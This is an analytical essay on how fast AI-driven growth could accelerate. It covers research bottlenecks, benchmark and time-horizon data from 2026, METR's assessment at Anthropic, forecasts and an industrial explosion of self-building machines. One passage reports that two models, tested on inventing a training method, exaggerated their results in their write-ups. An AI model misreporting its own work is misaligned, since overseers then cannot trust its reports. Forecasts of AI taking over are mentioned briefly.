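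The interviewed researchers considered only a tenfold cut in computing power, so their answers are weak evidence about the much larger cut that matters here. Thirty times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast would have 1/900 as much computing power for each hour of thought. The other two replies are better, but they do not show that AI research can do without large experiments. If it can't, AI progress will mostly keep pace with the supply of chips, and the first stage will be gradual because chip factories take years to build.

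### Tasks that still need people

A different bottleneck appears if AI can do most research tasks but not all of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks.

AI capability and efficiency both have to improve quickly enough, and neither can make up for the other. If capability lags, people doing the remaining tasks hold up everything else. If efficiency lags, a nearly constant supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Even an AI that could do every research task would be of limited use if a company could run only a few copies.

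Tadepalli estimated a version of r for each kind of progress. He got 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1, and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs across the ranges in published work, both were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. He has more trust in the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. The limit is therefore more likely to be the number of AI researchers that the chips can run than the range of tasks those researchers can do.

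The capability figure depends on the strong assumption that a task's difficulty for AI can be measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling of the task length AI can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But some short tasks, such as choosing which experiment is worth running, may stay hard for AI. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so a shortage of it would be an additional obstacle.

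Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop can already sustain an acceleration. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. By their rough calculation, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by 15% to sustain one. The actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, but it has been rising.

### Harder ideas

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. For example, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the difficulty comes from the problem, not from the people working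 on it.

The growth equation already includes this effect, as b. The outcome depends on whether b is larger than p, and one of Thorstad's own examples shows why rising difficulty need not prevent acceleration. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years while the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold. That is about 21 doublings of capacity for roughly four doublings of research effort, so r was about 5. If AI had been doing the research, and its labour supply had doubled each time chip capacity did, progress would have accelerated.

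The true figure for AI would be lower, because chip research also used a lot of equipment and money. The estimates for software are much closer to 1. Tadepalli lists central estimates from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models, and most of their ranges include values above and below 1. Returns will also worsen as software approaches its limits, so the loop could accelerate for a while and then slow down.

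### Training time

It takes about three months to train a new leading model. If software doubled every 11 days, as it does at the start of Davidson and Houlden's middle case, it would double eight times during one training run. The AI doing the research would be badly out of date by the time its successor was ready.

Developers can make some improvements without waiting for a full training run, such as adjusting an existing model or giving it better scaffolding, which takes days. They can also use gains in training efficiency to shorten runs instead of training stronger models. Cutting a run from three months to 11 days takes three doublings of efficiency, which is a small sacrifice if software can still improve a lot. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, and their results barely changed.

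Ord doubts that developers can keep shortening the whole process. An AI can rewrite its scaffolding in seconds, but repeating this with the same underlying model would soon stop helping. The changes that matter most, such as better methods for the main training run, take months. Progress could still be fast despite long training runs. If a company made many software improvements during each run, every new model could be a large advance on the last, and the public would see even steady research as a series of jumps.

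### Thorstad's wider critique

Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He considers this so unlikely initially that it needs very strong evidence. Besides ideas getting harder to find, he points to physical limits on energy and materials, and to slow components that can hold back a whole system. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, it can become at most ten times faster. The same limit applies in Tadepalli's model, but the part that AI cannot do keeps shrinking.

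Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

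Part of this argument depends on the choice of scale. Ord explains that a chess rating is based on the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. But Ord agrees that models based on efficiency describe an explosion of labour, not, strictly speaking, of intelligence. A million times as many AI researchers would do far more research, but nobody knows how much cleverer the systems they built would be.

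Genewein and colleagues share some of Thorstad's doubts. They call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and expect obstacles to turn it into an S-curve, though they say nobody knows when those obstacles will take effect in AI research. Davidson and Houlden include a ceiling in their model for the same reason. Their forecast is much more modest than the claim Thorstad disputes, since they think even 30 years of progress in a single year would require a major change in how AI works.

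Thorstad was right in 2024 that the philosophical arguments for an explosion offered little evidence about growth rates. Researchers have since produced estimates, but these are too close to the threshold to support confidence in a long explosion. His objections are strongest against growth that continues through many factors of ten, and much weaker against a burst that improves software a thousandfold and then fades. Such a burst could still be a distinct first stage.

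## What AI measurements show up to late 2026

If a software burst of that kind were beginning, AI ability should be rising faster than it used to, and AI companies should be completing more research. Measurements of both now exist, but they conflict in places, partly because scores on a single test can rise much faster than the ability it is meant to measure.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

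ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first to score 100%, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%.

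A steady rise in ability can produce a leap like this. Suppose a model's chance of solving a puzzle is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the model's ability minus the puzzle's difficulty. If all the puzzles are equally hard and x rises by 2 every few months, the scores are as follows.

| x | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

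Ability rises by the same amount at every step, but nearly all the change in the score comes in the three steps from 2% to 88%. A mixture of easy and hard puzzles would spread the change out. But people who design new tests usually pick problems that current models fail, so scores start near zero, where the curve is flat. Long puzzles make the rise even steeper. If a puzzle takes 20 moves, raising a model's accuracy on each move from 90% to 99% raises the share of puzzles it solves from 12% to 82%.

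The 30-point gap between Astra's two scores also shows how much a model's score can depend on the programs around it. A jump in one test score is therefore poor evidence of a jump in ability, and broader measures are a better guide.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its staff pay skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They run each model six times on every task and fit a curve of success rate against task length. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster.

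| Period | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 210 days |
| 2024 | about 185 days |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days |
| Update of November 2026 | about 110 days |

The first three figures come from Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, who noted that progress had come without very large jumps, even though companies had trained much bigger models. The last comes from Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons used to grow 3.3-fold a year and now grow about tenfold. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November 2026.

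A hyperbolic curve would produce shrinking doubling times. METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better, but that comparison used only models released up to March 2025, before most of the shortening. Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, without any change in the models.

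Estimates of long horizons are especially uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gives the example of two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At that time METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. It has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says the abilities most relevant to AI research are still getting harder to measure.

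AI Impacts' method measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represents. At one doubling every seven months, going from five hours to twelve takes about nine months, so Opus 4.6 was roughly six months early. At the top of the confidence interval, it was two years early. AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years, so neither would count. But at this pace, a ten-year jump would mean a rise of more than 100,000-fold in a single step, and a jump of two years could matter a great deal.

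A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon takes more improvement at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more. Like a test score, the horizon can jump even when ability rises smoothly.

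### One change of pace in the broad index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from different tests, so a leap in any single test has little effect on it. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, and that the speedup began in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by about 40% later that year.

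Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Since September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. This was a growth-rate jump, not a discontinuity. Its likely cause was a new method that people invented, so it is not evidence of AI improving itself. Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

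Publicly released models have stayed close to the new line. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and a gain of 14 points a year would bring that to 164.6 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which was out by then, scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. It scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

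On these figures, AI ability changed pace once, in 2024, and has risen in a straight line since. That is compatible with horizons that double at a steady rate, because each extra point on the index can stand for the same percentage gain, as with chess ratings. It is harder to reconcile with doubling times that keep shrinking.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so public scores could miss a recent acceleration. In August 2026, METR sent a small team to Anthropic for eleven weeks to look for one. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR published the findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

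METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other causes had played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the explanation.

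Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

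Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could support the view that Anthropic made one step up with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI.) Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says this evidence was itself open to several interpretations.

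METR also thinks it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### Google's account and two failed research projects

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). The company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. On 29 November, The News International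 reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

AI has done badly in tests of whether it can do research by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups exaggerated their results. Two newer models came closer, but they had already seen the method, so their results are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

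In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results.

METR's November tests are further evidence for this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

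### How AI can speed up research it cannot do alone

AI could still be speeding up research despite these failures. Suppose engineering takes 60% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole job then takes 46% as long, so the researcher can do about 2.2 times as much work, even if the AI is useless at choosing what to study. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI could do the remaining 40%.

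Google's two statements are also compatible. Ideas get harder to find, so even steady progress takes more and more research effort. If AI now supplies the extra effort that new staff and chips used to supply, it can be a major factor in progress without making progress any faster. Google and Anthropic may also be at different points, since the lower figure of 1.4 includes models from many companies.

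It is less certain that AI has sped up Anthropic by as much as METR thinks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates from METR's figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. (Taking 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same number.) Research also needs chips, so researchers' output has to rise by more than 1.7-fold to produce this speedup. If labour and computing power matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of 1, their output has to rise by 1.7², or about 2.9-fold.

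People who use the tools report smaller gains. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was asked. They reported a threefold gain in speed, but METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value. METR also gave tentative reasons to think the answers were too high.

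Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. He calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. But he assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

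Both estimates make a 2.9-fold gain look high, but they do not contradict it, because they date from several months before METR finished its work and Kwa's is a minimum. A real but smaller acceleration, perhaps nearer the 1.4 that METR gets from all developers' models, would fit more of the evidence.

### Real work lags behind the tests

Benchmarks consist mostly of tidy tasks whose answers a computer can check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees actually do. None, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

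*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons implied by index scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. If horizons for real work were growing at that pace too, Naam's finding would push the forecast dates back 18 months without changing the speed of the takeoff. Naam argues that they are growing more slowly. Between June and October, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work fell further behind the projections. This claim about slower growth is the more important half of his argument, but five months is a short period for establishing a trend.

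### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. After METR's report, the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted when a *superhuman AI researcher* would arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human team without AI.

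| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in *research taste* (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

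All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. So they think AI could quite possibly go from replacing AI researchers to outdoing nearly every expert within about a year.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data. One method also extrapolates research taste, the ability that looked weakest in METR's tests. The forecasters' model had also been far off, since even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. This could mean that AI is moving faster than the forecasters thought, or that METR's figure is too high. They gave most weight to the first explanation but admitted that they did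 not know why the model had gone wrong.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's views changed quickly in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) hardly changed their forecast dates, but by November they thought the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Forecasters who expected slower progress have mostly done worse. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had underestimated progress.

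The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects a longer wait and now predicts superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Christiano, by contrast, told Patel that very rapid progress was coming very soon and that AI might take over within six to twelve months. This is consistent with his position as the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, because by "slow" he always meant a smooth curve.

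His economic test is now harder to pass, though. An economy that doubles every 20 years cannot complete a four-year doubling in the next year or two. If AI outperforms nearly all experts by 2028 and transforms production soon afterwards, the first one-year doubling will probably begin before any four-year doubling has ended. The test could still be passed if AI takes several more years to transform production.

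### Nordhaus's tests and the size of the AI industry

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching sharp and lasting increase in economic growth, which he calls a singularity. In his model, the crucial number is the elasticity of substitution between information technology and other inputs. If it is above 1, people spend a larger share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, so the fastest-improving part of the economy also becomes the largest.

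Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the labour force is constant, technical progress makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. The rate of innovation never changes, but growth still slowly accelerates. The formula has the same form as Hanson's for growth modes, with a power of 0.2, so capital's share of income would take about 145 years to rise from a third to 90% if nobody saved more than before. Investment would shorten this, but the warning signs should still appear decades ahead.

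Nordhaus tested for six such signs. Productivity growth should be speeding up, but he found it slowing. Capital's share of income should be rising towards 100%. The other tests concern wages, the price and amount of capital, and how much of that capital is information technology. Hanson reports that four of the six moved in the opposite direction to the model's prediction. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100.

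His data end before the current AI boom, and his tests, which suit a gradual transition across the whole economy, would give little warning if AI grew very fast from a small base. The productivity figures that Jones and colleagues studied, which showed growth slowing up to 2019, have the same limitation.

AI companies' revenue is a better early indicator. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate early in 2026. By his count, OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in $100 billion a year by July. Growth has since slowed, at least at Anthropic, whose revenue rose about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026).

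That $100 billion is about a thousandth of gross world product, too little to have much effect on world growth. If this revenue grew tenfold a year and all of it were new output, it would add 0.9 percentage points to growth in the first year and 9 in the second. At 47% a quarter, or about 4.7-fold a year, it would add 0.4 points in the first year, 1.7 in the second and 8 in the third. Some of the revenue replaces other spending, so the actual effect would be smaller. On either path, national statistics could look almost normal until a year or two before AI dominated them.

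## The second stage: machines that build more machines

AI companies can multiply their revenue for a while with software alone, but an economy that doubles every year also needs more steel, power stations and buildings, and people still do much of the work of making them. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that this matters because raising people takes far longer than making machines. Factories can double the stock of equipment in a few weeks to a few months, but extra machines are useless without people to run them, so economies have to grow mainly by innovating. Hanson thinks the economy could double every month or so if factories could also make substitutes for almost all workers.

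Economists call this an *AK model*, because output equals the capital stock K multiplied by a constant A. If people reinvest a share s of output and a fraction d of the capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate sA − d. No input in the formula is in fixed supply, so growth continues without new inventions. Whether the economy doubles every month or every few years depends mostly on A, the annual output from a dollar's worth of machines and buildings.

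Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar tried to work out the speed of this second stage in *The Industrial Explosion*, which Forethought published in May 2025. They call it a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

### Why the physical loop comes second

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over office work and research before manual work, because manual jobs are more varied and the physical world is less predictable than a computer screen. Office work also produces documents and meeting notes that an AI can learn from, whereas recording how people handle objects is expensive.

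They also expect the physical loop to run more slowly once it starts. By their figures, the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, and the efficiency of robot technology doubles every one to four years. A company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but building the first few million robots would take years even after the design was perfected.

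Hanson expected the labour explosion to come first. He reasoned that if an intelligence explosion requires machines at least as smart as people, those machines could already replace workers. But AI has begun to speed up AI research while it still cannot do most people's jobs, which favours Davidson and Hadshar's order, in which the intelligence explosion comes first. Hanson's more general warning, that most feedback loops that sound powerful do not cause a great acceleration, applies to both loops. People can imagine thousands of feedback loops, but he counts only about five great accelerations since life began.

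### People working under AI direction

The first phase needs no new robots. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI follow the job and give advice, while other AI systems reorganise the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, and suggest it could happen within a few years.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
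| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Firms far above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | 2 | People who lose office jobs to AI could take up manual work |

The factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. The true figure is probably lower, because the factors overlap. The best firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers and own better equipment, and AI advice cannot supply the equipment. The third factor is also doubtful for the world as a whole, where manual workers already far outnumber office workers. Equipment also limits output even when staff are perfectly directed, as furnace capacity does in a steelworks.

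Even a smaller gain, tenfold over five years, would mean growth of 58% a year. But it would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Further growth at that pace would require machines that replace them.

### Two estimates of the first doubling time

In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. Factories would produce parts for the machines that make parts for other machines, so the network as a whole would be able to reproduce, though no single robot would copy itself. Most of the machines need not look like people, but the first ones might, because today's equipment is designed for human workers.

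Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how quickly such a network could double with present physical technology and plenty of AI to direct it. The first divides the value of a factory's buildings and machines by the value it adds in a year. Both this ratio and the next are upside down in their summary table. For American manufacturing in 2022, they give $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, but they must mean trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) puts the value added at $2,684.5 billion. The branches of manufacturing listed in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reprints official data, had about $5.46 trillion of capital.

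Dividing the second figure by the first gives two years, the time the factories need to produce output equal to their own value. If each new factory started producing as soon as it was built, growth would compound and the stock of factories would double in 1.4 years.

Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation ignores human labour, which is about half the cost of making physical capital. But automated factories could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of about a year or less.

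These figures also put the constant A for American manufacturing at 0.49. To double every month, the capital stock would have to grow at a continuous rate of 8.3 a year, so a dollar's worth of capital would have to produce about 17 times as much as it does now. Hanson's figure of weeks or months might be right for a single factory that buys its materials and parts from others, but it looks far too short for the whole network.

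The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that ran around the clock would work three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that good AI direction would make it twice as productive per hour, so it would earn $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

They then lengthen this estimate. The $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made the robot, because the owner can spread that cost over perhaps ten years. Recovering the cost of new factories within one year would raise that share tenfold. Factories also take one to two years to build, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive, if possible at all. These problems shrink at a doubling time of about two years, so Davidson and Hadshar move the estimate to between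 one and two years. They then lower it to a year or less by assuming that half the cost of building a robot today goes to human thinking, which AI would make almost free.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a similar calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and also get a payback time of under six months. But all such calculations use today's wages. Once robots were plentiful, they would compete with one another for work and earn much less. A short payback time therefore shows that investors would rush to build the first robots, but not that later ones would reproduce as quickly.

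Davidson and Hadshar give about a year in their main text, but their appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". The longer figure has better precedents. They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years when demand was high.

### Counting the whole supply chain

Factories also depend on mines, power stations and builders, which neither estimate covers properly. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, includes them in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The analysis uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. The technical details are in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

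Suppose people consume nothing and the economy reinvests everything it makes. Each industry's output then has three uses, which gives the equation

x = Mx + Rx + gEx

Here x is a list of every industry's yearly output, and g is the growth rate. M gives the materials that each industry uses up per dollar of output, R the replacements for worn-out equipment, and E the equipment it needs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest g that such an economy can sustain. Sustaining that rate requires one particular mix of industries, all growing at the same rate.

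If an economy has a single industry, and each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement parts, 40 cents are left to expand production. If a dollar of yearly output also requires 80 cents' worth of equipment, the equipment can grow at a rate of 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5 a year, and the economy doubles every 1.4 years.

The table converts Binder's growth rates for the full set of industries into doubling times in years. Each row keeps the obstacles from the rows above it and adds one more.

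| | Plants keep their current hours | Wartime hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and chips replace labour | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Buildings and equipment arrive late | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Replacing workers adds little to the doubling time because Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body can do the work of about four people. If robots and computing power both cost ten times as much as he assumes, the doubling time in the second row rises to between 1.0 and 2.1 years. Less detailed tables for America and 15 other rich countries with usable data give doubling times between 1.0 and 1.8 years when labour is free, so the result is not specific to American industry. Running every plant every hour of the week would only about double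 its output, which is another reason to doubt that AI-directed workers could produce ten times as much with existing equipment.

Consumption makes the biggest difference in the table. Binder's last row uses a standard economic rule for balancing present and future consumption, under which people reinvest a little over half of output. He thinks competition would push that share higher, because a country or company that reinvested less would fall behind its rivals within a few years. At present, people consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment only replaces worn-out capital.

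Today's economy is also far from the mix of industries that would grow fastest. Machinery would have to rise from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%. Binder modelled the change and found that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions. So even if AI able to do every job arrived overnight, physical growth would build up over several years.

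Binder measures physical output and does not try to convert it into gross world product. Manufactured goods would become very cheap while human services became relatively expensive, so steel and robots could double every year while gross world product grew more slowly. His calculation also assumes that machines can do all the work, and his method cannot test that assumption. As he points out, economists who predict that AI will add only a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that machines will not do all the work.

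### How quickly the doublings could shorten

The table assumes that production methods never improve. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calls that assumption too conservative, because people designed today's methods to save expensive labour and to suit human bodies. Davidson and Hadshar use *experience curves* to estimate the effect of improvement. These curves describe how costs fall by a steady fraction each time total production doubles. If robots become twice as easy to make, they can multiply twice as fast.

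Trustworthy data on robots do not exist, so Davidson and Hadshar collected figures for other products. Production has to double between 1 and 2.5 times to halve the cost of computer hardware, and between 2 and 10 times to halve the cost of energy technologies. For the economy as a whole, they use 3 doublings. They guess that robots need between 1 and 5.

If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before. This is the hyperbolic equation again, with B equal to one-third. The results below assume that the first doubling takes one year.

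| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Doublings until the pace reaches one a week | Time until then | Limit for all later doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 | about 17 | 4.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 5 | about 29 | 7.6 years | 7.7 years |

In the middle row, the economy would go from doubling once a year to doubling once a week in under five years, and would become more than 100,000 times larger.

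Davidson and Hadshar estimate that there could be 100 trillion robots if they ran on 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each used as much power as a human body. That is a billion times the number of humanoid robots ever made, so reaching it would take about 30 doublings. If the experience curve held for all 30, the doubling time would fall to a few hours, or to less than a second on their most optimistic assumption.

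A doubling time of less than a second is a sign that the calculation has gone wrong, partly because of its starting point. Humanoid robots are so rare that they could multiply a billionfold, but the rest of the economy could not. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that people already use energy equal to 0.01% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, so reaching 5% would mean growing only 500-fold, or about nine doublings. On the middle curve, that would shorten the doubling time to about six and a half weeks. More efficient machines could allow more doublings, but steelworks and power stations have been getting cheaper for more than a century, and their builders have much less experience left to gain than robot makers do. Davidson and Hadshar admit that any equipment that improved more slowly than robots could delay everything else.

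Solar panels show that an experience curve can last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that their price has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That is about 17 doublings, as many as the middle row of the table needs. But those doublings took almost fifty years, during which researchers were also improving the technology, so the data cannot show how far the price would have fallen if companies had built the same panels within five years.

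Machines can also get cheaper without becoming available any sooner. If the economy doubled every week, a machine that spent a month in transit would miss four doublings before it started work. At that pace, delays would matter more than costs, and most experience curves don't measure delays.

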